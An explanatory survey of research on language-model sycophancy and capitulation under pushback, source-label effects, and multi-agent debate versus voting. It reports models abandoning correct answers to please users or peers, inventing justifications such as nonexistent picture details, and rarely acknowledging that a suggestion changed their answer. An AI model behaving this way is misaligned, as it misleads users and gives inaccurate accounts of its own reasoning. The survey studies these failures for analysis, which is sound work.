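Across 32,270 challenges, the increase in capitulation over the control ranged from 6.18 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 72.75 for Inkling. Accuracy on the same kinds of questions varied less, from 41.3% to 68.9%, and was a poor predictor of how much a model capitulated. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same accuracy, at 54.2% and 54.4%, but the user's claims raised capitulation by 66.43 points in Claude and 37.91 in GPT.

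Some models abandoned right answers even about things they could see. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 70.8% of its right answers to the simplest questions, such as how many blocks are in a stack. Grok 4.6 abandoned 2.3% of its right answers to those questions, but 26.4% when asked what would happen if part of the scene changed. Grok's pattern seems more sensible, since a model has better reason to doubt a long inference than a count.

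A model that resists false claims can also resist true ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the least likely to accept a false claim but also gained the least from a true one, with corrections only 15.36 points above its control. Grok resisted false claims nearly as well, with 10.84 points of added capitulation, but its corrections rose by 27.96 points.

The user test and the peer test used different questions and ended with different instructions, so their rates aren't directly comparable. The user test's results are still a warning for go-betweens who paraphrase another assistant's critique. If the go-between writes "Actually, the answer is 12," the first assistant sees it as the user's claim because nothing shows that it came from a model.

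### Why the two experiments differ

Every objection in *Who Flips?* wrongly challenged a correct answer. Real peers in GRIP sometimes agreed with the model, and sometimes disagreed because the model had made a mistake. This is probably the main reason the results differ, and GRIP's comparison of real and invented peers supports it. The same ten models looked at the same kinds of images in both conditions, so neither the images nor the age of the models can explain why invented peers did more damage. But the invented peers always contradicted the model and always agreed with one another, and the experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

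The studies also tested different models. *Who Flips?* includes Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, while GRIP tested commercial models in September 2026. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined eight models from two families. In the smallest, pushback turned right answers wrong more often than it turned wrong answers right, but the two rates were about equal by 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a common measure of size). In GRIP, the less accurate of two models from the same company was also far easier to mislead with invented peers. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 61.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12.0, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 46.8 and Claude Opus 5 lost 16.2.

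Pictures may make a right answer easier to defend, because the model can look at them again. On an MMLU question, it often has only its memory to rely on, and some subjects are open to argument. Flip rates in *Who Flips?* ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. Peer quality also affected answers in the text-only experiments of *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a model endorsed a falsehood 14.2% of the time with no peers, 9.0% when its peers were all correct, and 32.6% when they were all wrong.

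Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found a less favorable balance in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When all six simulated peers were wrong, the models capitulated 62.9% of the time, up from 15.6% with mixed peers. When all six were right, corrections rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%. In GRIP, by contrast, unanimous peers added more corrections than capitulations in every model. Likely reasons for the difference include the age and size of the models and the fact that the six peers gave only an answer, while GRIP's peers also gave a justification. Qu and colleagues point out that a bare answer may create doubt without helping a model solve a problem it had failed. Their baseline also differed from GRIP's, because half of the mixed peers already gave the right answer.

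Greater use of reasoning doesn't explain the gap between *Who Flips?* and GRIP. Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, which let them work through a problem at length before replying. Jawaid and colleagues set reasoning effort to "none" for four models and "low" for five, and the tenth had no such setting. Neither experiment shows how current models behave when they reason at length about an objection.

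### Two reasoning models that argue honestly

In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size, debated 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model, chosen at random, answered first. The other read its answer and short explanation, looked for flaws and gave its own answer. If they disagreed, the first model could defend its answer or change it, and the second could then do the same. Neither had instructions to defend a particular side.

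One question asks whether talent affects how hard students work, given that both help students get into elite institutions and that the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. DeepSeek answered yes because the correlation was strong. Qwen replied that the admissions process alone could produce the correlation, since a less talented student needs to have worked harder to get in. DeepSeek accepted this and changed its answer to no, which was correct.

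Qwen's accuracy rose from 84.16% before debate to 89.41% after, and DeepSeek's rose from 78.03% to 87.45%. Each model's figures appear to cover the questions on which it went first. Both models improved most on counterfactual questions, which ask how things would have turned out under different circumstances. Qwen gained 8.82 points on these and DeepSeek gained 12.10. When the models disagreed at first, debate changed wrong answers to right ones far more often than it changed right answers to wrong ones.

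DeepSeek, the weaker model here, finished above the stronger model's unaided score, which GPT-5.6 Sol did not do in GRIP. The stronger model improved too, so the benefit didn't come only from DeepSeek copying a better partner.

The yes-or-no format helped because when two models disagree on such a question, one of them must be right, and a model that gives up a wrong answer must switch to the right one. Neither is guaranteed with open-ended questions. Vamosi and Forkert also tested only one pair of models and had no control in which each model reconsidered its answer alone. Of DeepSeek's debate replies, 22.6% were 100 characters or less, sometimes just "yes" or "no". Replies that short contain almost no argument, so some of Qwen's improvement may have come from taking a second look.

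Honest disagreement doesn't always help, especially among small models. *SLMJury* (2026) had three copies of Qwen3-4B debate whether answers were correct. When the copies disagreed at first, wrong peers persuaded the copy that was right to change its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases. Accuracy was 87.04% with debate, compared with 87.81% for a single copy. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in teams of ten copies. The teams abandoned up to 70% of their right answers after the copies read their peers' responses. Having the same models check their work alone was at least as accurate and used less than half as much text. Those debates ran for several rounds, so they also involve the separate problem of groups converging on an answer.

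### What a capitulation looks like to the relay

A model's stated confidence is of little use for detecting when it has abandoned a right answer. In GRIP, GPT-5.6 Luna's average confidence rose by 0.033 on a 0-to-1 scale in the condition where invented peers caused it to abandon most of its right answers. Models in Vamosi and Forkert's debates often became more confident after their opponent persuaded them.

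The wording of a reply is somewhat more informative, but it mainly shows whether the model has switched. In *Who Flips?*, replies that abandoned a right answer contained about six times as many phrases such as "good point" and "upon reconsideration" as replies that kept it, and they were shorter (about 1,150 characters compared with 1,800). A model that has just corrected a real mistake might well write the same things. The model's first answer may offer a better clue, since answers that were later abandoned contained more hedging.

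When the application displays the model's reasoning, reading it may help the go-between notice a right answer that the final reply dropped. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models that, under pressure, still reached the right answer in their written reasoning but gave a wrong one in the final reply.

A model can also stop defending a right answer without settling on another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* distinguishes this from switching to a wrong answer. For one very small Qwen model, whether emotional or plain pushback produced more failures depended on whether non-committal answers counted as failures, though only one of the two results was statistically significant. Someone reading a vague reply in a chat window can also find it hard to tell whether the assistant has changed its mind.

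The most reliable check is to ask the assistant which part of its first answer was wrong and then look at that part. In one GRIP example, a model gave up a right answer after three invented peers contradicted it, and reported a confidence of 0.99 both before and after. It justified the new answer by describing three neighboring holes in the picture. Looking at the picture would have shown that it had no such holes.

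## Whose claim the model thinks it is reading

A relay who brings an objection back to the first assistant can write "I think the answer is C", "another AI says it's C" or "an expert says it's C". This attribution can change how often the model accepts the same objection. Researchers call a model's excessive deference to its user sycophancy and usually explain it as a result of training on human approval, which rewards agreement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested that explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* by keeping a false claim fixed and changing who made it.

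### One false claim under several labels

The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and kept the ones each model got right. For the false claim, they used the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated highest, so the four models faced a plausible mistake instead of a random one.

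In the single-turn version, the claim came in the same message as the question. In the multi-turn version, the model had already answered correctly, and the user then asked "Are you sure?" and made the claim. The researchers measured how often the model switched to the wrong option.

| Source of the claim | Example of the wording | Compared with the user's own claim |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral third party | "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was…" | Models followed it less often |
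| User | "I believe the answer is…" | |
| Expert | "A professor who teaches this subject says…" | Models followed it far more often |
| Several agreeing sources | "Two independent subject experts agree…" | Models followed them far more often |
| Lookup tool | The model calls a tool, which returns the wrong answer | Models followed it far more often |

The lookup tool was particularly influential, but most models gave way almost as often when the user merely reported that a tool had returned the answer. The apparent evidence seems to have mattered more than whether it came directly from the tool or through the user. Claims the user presented as their own ("I believe") also swayed the models more than claims attributed to others ("someone else said"), though they are no better evidence.

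The same patterns held in the multi-turn version. But for the same question and wrong answer, adoption in the two versions correlated at only 0.49, so a model that ignores a claim in one version may accept it in the other.

The experiment never attributed a claim to another AI. The closest sources were another person, a friend, an unnamed "independent source" and a lookup tool, so the results don't show how these models would treat "ChatGPT says the answer is C".

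### Where "another AI" might rank

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) did test that label in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* on four older models: Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. Before answering a yes-or-no question, each model read that up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right about half the time, regardless of the label.

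When nine sources were all wrong, the models agreed with experts on 36.5% of reading-comprehension questions and with other language models on 16.0%. The models got about 11% of these questions wrong without any outside answer, so nine mistaken language models added about five percentage points and nine mistaken experts added about 25. On all three question types in the study, the results for friends were within two points of those for language models.

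Bajaj and Tiganj also had one person and one language model disagree. This led the model being tested to change its answer on only 4% to 13% of questions. When the person was described as a human expert, 81% to 95% of those changes were toward the person, depending on the type of question. When the person was described as a friend, only 28% to 40% were, and most were toward the other language model.

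In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the neutral third party, who was sometimes a friend, had less influence than the user, so "another AI says" probably influences a model less than "I think", and much less than "an expert says". But this ranking combines results from different models and question types, and neither study compared all three labels.

### When deferring to a source makes sense

Shapira and colleagues also described the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed its false claim more often as the stated accuracy rose.

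Some of that deference is reasonable. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model is 95% sure of its answer and gives the remaining 5% to the option the source names. If the source is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong options, it is 81 times as likely to name an option that is right as to name that option when another one is right:

0.9 ÷ (0.1/9) = 81

The odds against the named option drop from 19 to 1 to about 1 to 4, so the model should switch. For a source that is right half the time, the ratio is only 9, and the model should keep its answer. The model should be somewhat more suspicious of a tempting wrong option than this calculation suggests, because an unreliable source is especially likely to choose it.

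Shapira and colleagues therefore judge a change of answer by the evidence the model had, not by whether the new answer was right. They don't claim that models perform calculations like this one, and other research suggests that models don't. Kumaran (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that older models gave too much weight to opposing advice relative to agreeing advice. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), models followed wrong endorsements more often as the endorser's stated expertise rose, and they became more confident in the resulting errors. Reasoning models were about as susceptible as the others.

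### Whether the model is trying to please

Shapira and colleagues put two different wrong answers in one prompt, for instance one from a university professor and one from the user. To keep the comparison fair, they swapped the answers between the two sources and changed the order of the statements. When the models abandoned their own answers, they sided more often with the source that seemed more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. If models deferred to users mainly to please them, they should have favored the user's claim.

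The researchers then varied who would see the answer. They told the models either that the user would see it and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. Both times, they said the score depended only on factual correctness. Models that ignored these instructions would show no difference between audiences, so the researchers also asked them questions about the instructions and gave them a points game in which the best choice sometimes depended on whether the user received the reply. The user's false claim had about the same effect with either audience.

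This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to suit whoever was watching, but weaker evidence about how the behavior arose. A model that learned to agree because people rewarded agreement could keep agreeing when the user can't see the answer.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that deference to users is one form of in-context updating, a general tendency to revise answers in response to information in the conversation. On this view, deference becomes sycophancy when the model gives a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves.

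### Removing a thousand weights

To test whether deference to users and updating from other sources share a mechanism, the researchers removed some of the weights, the numbers a model learns during training, from two small open models. They collected 512 examples of each model giving in to a user. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if they set it to zero:

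estimated effect = −*w* × ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*

Here *ℓ* is the loss, which is higher when a reply is less likely. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest, about one in ten million of those they could have chosen.

On new questions with the same kinds of user pressure, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing random weights of similar size made almost no difference. Most of the models' other abilities changed little, although Qwen's MMLU score fell from 67.9% to 64.3%.

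None of the 512 examples involved an outside source, but removing the weights also made the models less responsive to experts, reference works and tools. The table shows in log-odds how far a claim moved each model toward the claimed answer. Each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
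| Reliable source, wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User, right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source, right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the intervention reduced the effect of a user's false claims by 35% and that of a reliable source's correct claims by 53%, so it reduced useful updating more than sycophancy. In Qwen, it reduced sycophancy more, by 42% compared with 25% for useful updating.

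The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About 39% of the weights they found for Llama and 30% for Qwen were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while weights selected for recalling facts overlapped by 1% or less. The two behaviors share some weights but differ enough that it may be possible to separate them. Nobody has run this test on the four commercial models.

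Removing the weights didn't consistently reduce other kinds of sycophancy, such as overly positive feedback on a user's work. A go-between who asks for comments on "my draft" may therefore face a different problem from one who writes "I think the answer is C".

### Deference that comes from later training

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training and found that no single habit explains all of the models' behavior. Base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained as assistants, already gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable person's when the claim came with the question. This fits Shapira and colleagues' explanation.

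Base models mostly kept their answers when a user followed up with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training abandoned right answers more often than its base model. When the follow-up named another answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model weighing evidence should be harder to sway when it is surer of its answer.

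A relayed critique normally follows an answer the model has already given, so the older explanation, that training teaches assistants to go along with people, may still account for part of what happens in a relay.

### Firm models and open models

Shapira and colleagues tested four commercial models and found that those less likely to adopt a user's claim were also less likely to adopt a credible source's claim. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. It adopted the source's claim 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

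These figures combine good and bad changes. On half the questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the user or source supplied the right one. A model that accepted every correct claim and rejected every false one would score 50%. If the two halves count equally, Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the credible sources' correct answers, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the false ones.

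Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy had the same trade-off. One was, "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back." It mentioned only the user, but the models also became less likely to follow other sources. Across such interventions, the drops in the two adoption rates correlated at 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

Opus 5 may still respond to good evidence despite its low score. In this experiment, it saw only each source's answer and reputation. A model told that "a standard textbook" gives the answer as C can't read the textbook, so it has some reason to prefer its own reasoning. In Jawaid and colleagues' picture test, Opus 5 corrected most of its mistakes when peers gave reasons for the right answer, and Grok 4.6 was both firm and fairly open.

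### What happens when the source supplies evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of pressure and evidence separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model's answer was right, the user proposed a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" When its answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. The table averages the results over four sets of questions.

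| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after the note |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, as the trade-off predicts, but the gaps differ greatly in size. Qwen3-8B gave up right answers 53 points less often than Llama-3.1-8B, but corrected wrong ones only 7 points less often. So a model can resist pressure much better than another and still respond to evidence nearly as well.

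Training the models to resist pressure often damaged their ability to update. On a set of fact-checking questions, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 32.9 points but also reduced its corrections by 53.7. Training each model to both resist pressure and update improved both behaviors in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions about obscure people and things, yielding fell by 46.9 points and corrections rose by 13.5.

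Ma and colleagues emphasize the seven failures, but the nine successes are just as informative because they show that the trade-off is a common side effect, not an inevitable one. However, the test was easier than a real relay in one way, because the notes always supported the right answer. A model that believed every note would have scored perfectly on updating.

### A paper by an AI agent

A relay also uses labels when asking a model to judge something, as in "this answer is from ChatGPT". Chae and colleagues found that a label alone can shift a model's scores. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic label on 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that requires authors to describe how they used AI. They changed only that description and had six AI models review the papers and score them from 0 to 10.

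Descriptions of AI help with writing, code or research didn't significantly change any reviewer's ratings. Three reviewers rated papers lower when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step. When asked for a rating alone, Gemini 4 Argon lowered its average by 0.48 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.19. The most likely rating from Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, fell by 0.11. The changes for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro weren't statistically significant. All six gave lower ratings when told that AI had done everything.

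These penalties can matter near a cutoff, even though they look small. One simulation accepted the top 27.4% of papers. If each accepted paper had been the only one to disclose an agent's role, Sonnet's rejection rate for those papers would have been 18 percentage points higher than on a second reading without the disclosure. For Argon, the difference was 16 points.

Leysen and colleagues consider this a bias because the papers were otherwise identical and the reviewers hadn't checked the code or data. But a reviewer that can't check them might reasonably trust some experimenters more than others. Whether the discount is fair depends on how often agents make mistakes that their supervisors miss, which the study didn't measure. The study also used one wording for each level of AI involvement, and none of the reviewers came from OpenAI.

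Writing a review first seemed to weaken the label's effect. The agent penalty shrank for all five language models, falling from 0.48 to 0.32 for Argon. Flash lowered its rating of a paper labeled as all-AI by 4.12 points when asked only for a rating, but by 0.51 after writing a review. A go-between who wants a judgment of the answer rather than its author might therefore ask for specific criticisms before a verdict, or not say who wrote the answer.

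### What relabeling a critique changes

A model is more likely to accept a critique if it is told that the critique comes from an expert, whether or not the critique is right. Suppose 60 of a critic's 100 objections are sound, and the expert label makes the model accept an extra 20% of both the sound and the unsound ones. The model gains 12 corrections and loses 8 right answers. If only 40 of the objections are sound, it gains 8 and loses 12. The label helps only if the critic is right more often than wrong, and a go-between who knows this is the case can truthfully tell the model so.

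Presenting evidence as the user's own opinion can make a model less likely to correct its answer. When Ma and colleagues introduced the same reference notes with "I think" instead of "Here is a reference note", correction rates fell by 7 to 15 points, depending on the model. If the critic has quoted the lease, the go-between should therefore pass on the quotation and its source, because "I think the increase isn't allowed" omits the evidence the first assistant could check.

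The text that follows the label can also matter a great deal. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), users suggested wrong answers to a set of exercises. Performance fell by 7% when the suggestion came with a deliberately faulty argument, and by 34% when it came with a wrong solution written by another model. These solutions came from the best-performing model that had made a mistake on each exercise. Someone who pastes in a strong assistant's full reasoning after "I think" may apply far more pressure than the label suggests.

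Asking the model whether the label affected its answer is unlikely to help. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with and without a user's suggestion. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of eleven leading models acknowledged it in 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but also credited the suggestion in 23% of cases where it had made no difference. A relay can run a rough version of the same test by copying the conversation through the first answer into two new chats, then sending the critique with the label in one and without it in the other.

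## Agreement after debate, and how many opinions it represents

If a go-between keeps carrying messages between assistants, the assistants will often end up agreeing. Whether that makes the answer more likely to be right depends on how they came to agree.

### Independent and copied agreement

Suppose three people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right on 51.2% of questions and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the second and third people copy the first, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one person.

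The two groups differ even more when their answers are unanimous. The independent voters all make the same mistake on only 0.8% of questions, so when they all agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. The copiers always agree, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than the first person's answer alone.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. A standard formula converts *n* voters whose errors are correlated into an effective number of independent opinions:

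effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two voters' errors. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of the share of votes that are right. Correlation increases this variance, and the effective number is how many independent votes would have the same variance.

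The table applies the formula to three voters who are each right 80% of the time, assuming they all give one voter's answer on a fraction *r* of the questions and answer independently on the rest.

| Correlation *r* | Effective opinions | Majority is right | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 87.2% | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

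Adding voters helps less and less, because the effective number of voters can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand voters are worth fewer than two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes the same limit for panels of AI judges.

Errors can also be correlated without copying, because some questions are hard for all the assistants. To find out what an exchange adds, researchers need a comparison group that never communicates.

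### Copies that debate and copies that think alone

Batra and colleagues made that comparison in *Who Convinced Whom?* They assembled MAD Bench (MAD stands for multi-agent debate), a set of 2,400 questions divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety. The questions include whether bats are blind, whether a school should group pupils by ability, and whether an assistant should answer "How do I crack open a beer?" Only 1,700 of the questions have a reference answer. On the other 700, a change of answer can show influence but not improvement.

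Three copies of one model answered each question separately. They then revised their answers over three rounds, each reading its own last reply and those of the other two. In the control condition, the copies went through the same rounds without seeing each other's replies. The researchers ran the experiment with each of three fairly small open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) and extended the exchange to twelve rounds on 600 of the questions.

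They first looked at when a change of answer is settled. They took replies in which a copy had changed its answer, removed the reasoning, and made the copy answer immediately. For Qwen, this forced answer already matched the eventual one in 65.4% of changes during debate and 22.3% in the control, compared with 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. When a copy had kept its answer, the forced answer matched in 97% to 99% of cases in both debate and the control.

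So a copy had often, in effect, switched as soon as it had read the other replies, and the reasoning it then wrote justified a choice it had already made. Some gap between debate and control is expected, because a debating copy can usually see the new answer in another copy's reply, while a copy on its own has to find one. But a relay should still be cautious when an assistant changes its answer and fluently explains why the critic was right, because the explanation doesn't show that the assistant checked the criticism before accepting it.

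In a further test on Qwen, inserting neutral filler before the forced answer left the gap between debate and control at about 47 points, while inserting the model's reasoning about a different question reduced it to 4.6 points. Batra and colleagues conclude that unrelated reasoning doesn't preserve the effect. But most of the reduction came from a rise in the control's rate of matching answers, to 48.0%, and it isn't clear why unrelated reasoning should raise that rate.

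### Which part of a message persuades

To see what had persuaded the copies, the researchers showed them different versions of a disagreeing reply and measured the odds that a copy would choose the other copy's answer over its own. For Qwen, seeing only the other answer multiplied these odds by about 1.8, seeing only the reasoning by 3.7, and seeing the full reply by 7. When the separate effects of the answer and the reasoning were added on a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the total in Qwen and 60% in Gemma.

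These shares may be too high, because the researchers removed only the line that stated the final answer, and the reasoning could still have revealed it. Because the test also combined right and wrong replies, it shows that reasoning is persuasive but not that the copies could tell good reasoning from bad.

Another test swapped the labels on two replies, so that a copy saw the other's reply labeled as its own and vice versa. Qwen copies favored the text labeled as their own by a factor of 2.1, Llama copies by 3.0 and Gemma copies by 3.7. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt made almost no difference.

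The researchers also described a reply's author as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how the odds of adopting the author's answer changed, where 2 means the odds doubled.

| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person to professor | 1.08 | 1.01 | 2.2 |
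| Poor record to strong record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| No description to professor with a poor record | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Track record mattered more than status in all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than an author with no description. Models in other experiments may have deferred so readily to experts partly because a title suggests a good record when there is no other information. A go-between who knows how often a critic has been right on similar questions can help the first assistant more by sharing that record than by naming the critic.

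### What happened to the groups

On questions where every copy of Qwen gave a readable answer, accuracy was 88.0% with a majority vote on the first answers and 89.2% after debate. Across all questions, the gain would have been about three points, but only because unreadable first answers counted against the vote.

| Result | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the first vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +1.2 |
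| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with the control (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Effective opinions after three rounds of debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Effective opinions after three rounds alone | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, if the copies first disagreed | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Unanimous after twelve rounds alone, if the copies first disagreed | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

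Even without communicating, three copies of one model amounted to fewer than two independent opinions, because they tended to fail on the same questions. Debate removed most of the remaining independence. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, the effective number of independent opinions after twelve rounds was between 1.02 and 1.07 with debate and between 1.70 and 2.10 without it. An effective number of 1.07 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9.

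An answer with an effective number near 1 counts as about one opinion rather than three, but it can still be good. Three copies that all adopt the best of their first answers are also perfectly correlated, and the shared answer here was a little more accurate than the first vote.

Debate also removes most split votes, which are a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. Over all 600 questions in the longer test, Qwen's copies ended in agreement 83.6% of the time when they worked alone and 99.3% of the time after debate. The unanimous answer was wrong on 13.7% of questions after debate, compared with 8.8% in the control.

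### Debate compared with a vote

The small gain over voting fits earlier work. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared a majority vote among five copies of a model with nine forms of debate, which varied in length and in who read whose replies. Across seven sets of questions, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting also took less computation because it used only the first answers. The researchers conclude that voting accounts for most of the gains usually credited to debate.

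Qwen's result, however, depends heavily on the arithmetic questions, where the vote scored 99% and the form of debate that did best overall scored 76%. Without arithmetic, the vote averages 73.2% and that form of debate 73.4%. Llama's vote stays more than two points ahead with or without arithmetic. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) also reports that results differed by task, with voting doing better on reasoning and methods that require agreement doing slightly better on questions of knowledge.

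Technical limits can also make debate look worse than it is. Choi and colleagues' procedure limits replies to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Batra and colleagues found that this limit cut off 28% to 50% of Qwen3.5-9B's replies before the final answer, so they raised it. The older Qwen model may not have had this problem.

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model that treats each copy's belief as an urn of colored balls. Suppose an urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The copy draws a ball to choose its answer, then adds a matching ball for each answer it receives. If five answers come from copies with the same 60% belief, about three will be right and two wrong. The urn then holds nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. A single debate may drift toward or away from the right answer, but the average belief stays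 where it started, a property that makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

The conclusion follows from the assumption that copies count answers without judging the arguments. If right arguments persuade more often than wrong ones, the copies' average accuracy will rise. In the experiments, it stayed roughly flat from round to round, consistent with the model.

Debate can make a group's majority answer less accurate even if its members' average accuracy doesn't change. In the example of the three voters, if each were still right 80% of the time but they all made the same errors, the majority's accuracy would fall from 89.6% to 80%. Copies of one model would lose less accuracy this way because their errors already overlap before the debate, which may be why debate did no worse than voting on MAD Bench.

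### How often a wrong majority is overturned

Whether debate helps depends largely on what happens when most of the group is wrong. On MAD Bench, when the first majority was wrong, debating copies of Qwen and Llama ended up unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, when they worked alone. When a group split two to one and later became unanimous, it settled on the first majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. The copies of Qwen and Gemma were following the majority regardless of the truth, since that share was about the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

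Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied the same problem with logic puzzles in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*. The models have to work out which characters are knights, knaves or spies from the statements the characters make about one another. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. Teams of models, usually three, proposed a full solution, then discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion.

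A model that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. When a model began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.6%. Correcting a mistake is harder than keeping a right answer, but the differences between models suggest that weaker ones were more likely to go along with the group. After allowing for initial accuracy and other differences, teams with no clear majority at the start did better in the end.

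The puzzles also produced some of the largest gains reported for debate. Teams solved 17.3% of four-character puzzles before the discussion and 69.3% after it. With eight characters, they went from 3.3% to 36.0%. These gains are weaker evidence against Choi and colleagues than they appear, because the study had no control in which models worked through the characters one at a time alone. Going step by step could account for much of the gain. A stronger model, GPT-5, also settled questions on which the team reached no consensus.

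Sometimes the group doesn't have the right answer. Hao and colleagues looked at 1,811 cases in which a copy of GPT-4o was wrong and kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. None of the other four copies had the right answer in 49.2% of these cases, and most of the four had it in only 11.3%.

### Stronger and more varied groups

Defenders of debate can reply that copies of one small model are a poor test of it. Models from different companies might bring different knowledge, and stronger models might better recognize a sound argument. In the logic puzzles, the strongest teams did best, and mixing strong models gave a modest further gain.

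Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested the effect of variety by forming 80 teams of three different models from a set of 23 open models. They compared three rounds of debate with a vote over nine separate answers from the same members, so both methods produced nine answers. Debate scored 1.04 points lower than voting on average. However, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model.

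Both results can be true because variety helps a vote as well. When the members of a team make different mistakes, a vote on their separate answers already cancels out many errors, and a debate has to do better than that. In a smaller test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the models read one another's answers once, then barely changed through five rounds. Someone relaying answers between assistants therefore has little reason to expect much from a fourth or fifth round.

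Ferreira and colleagues also found that debates were sometimes too long for a model to process. Correcting this changed debate's overall result against voting from a 1.8-point loss to a tie, so older results that show debate losing by a point or two deserve some suspicion.

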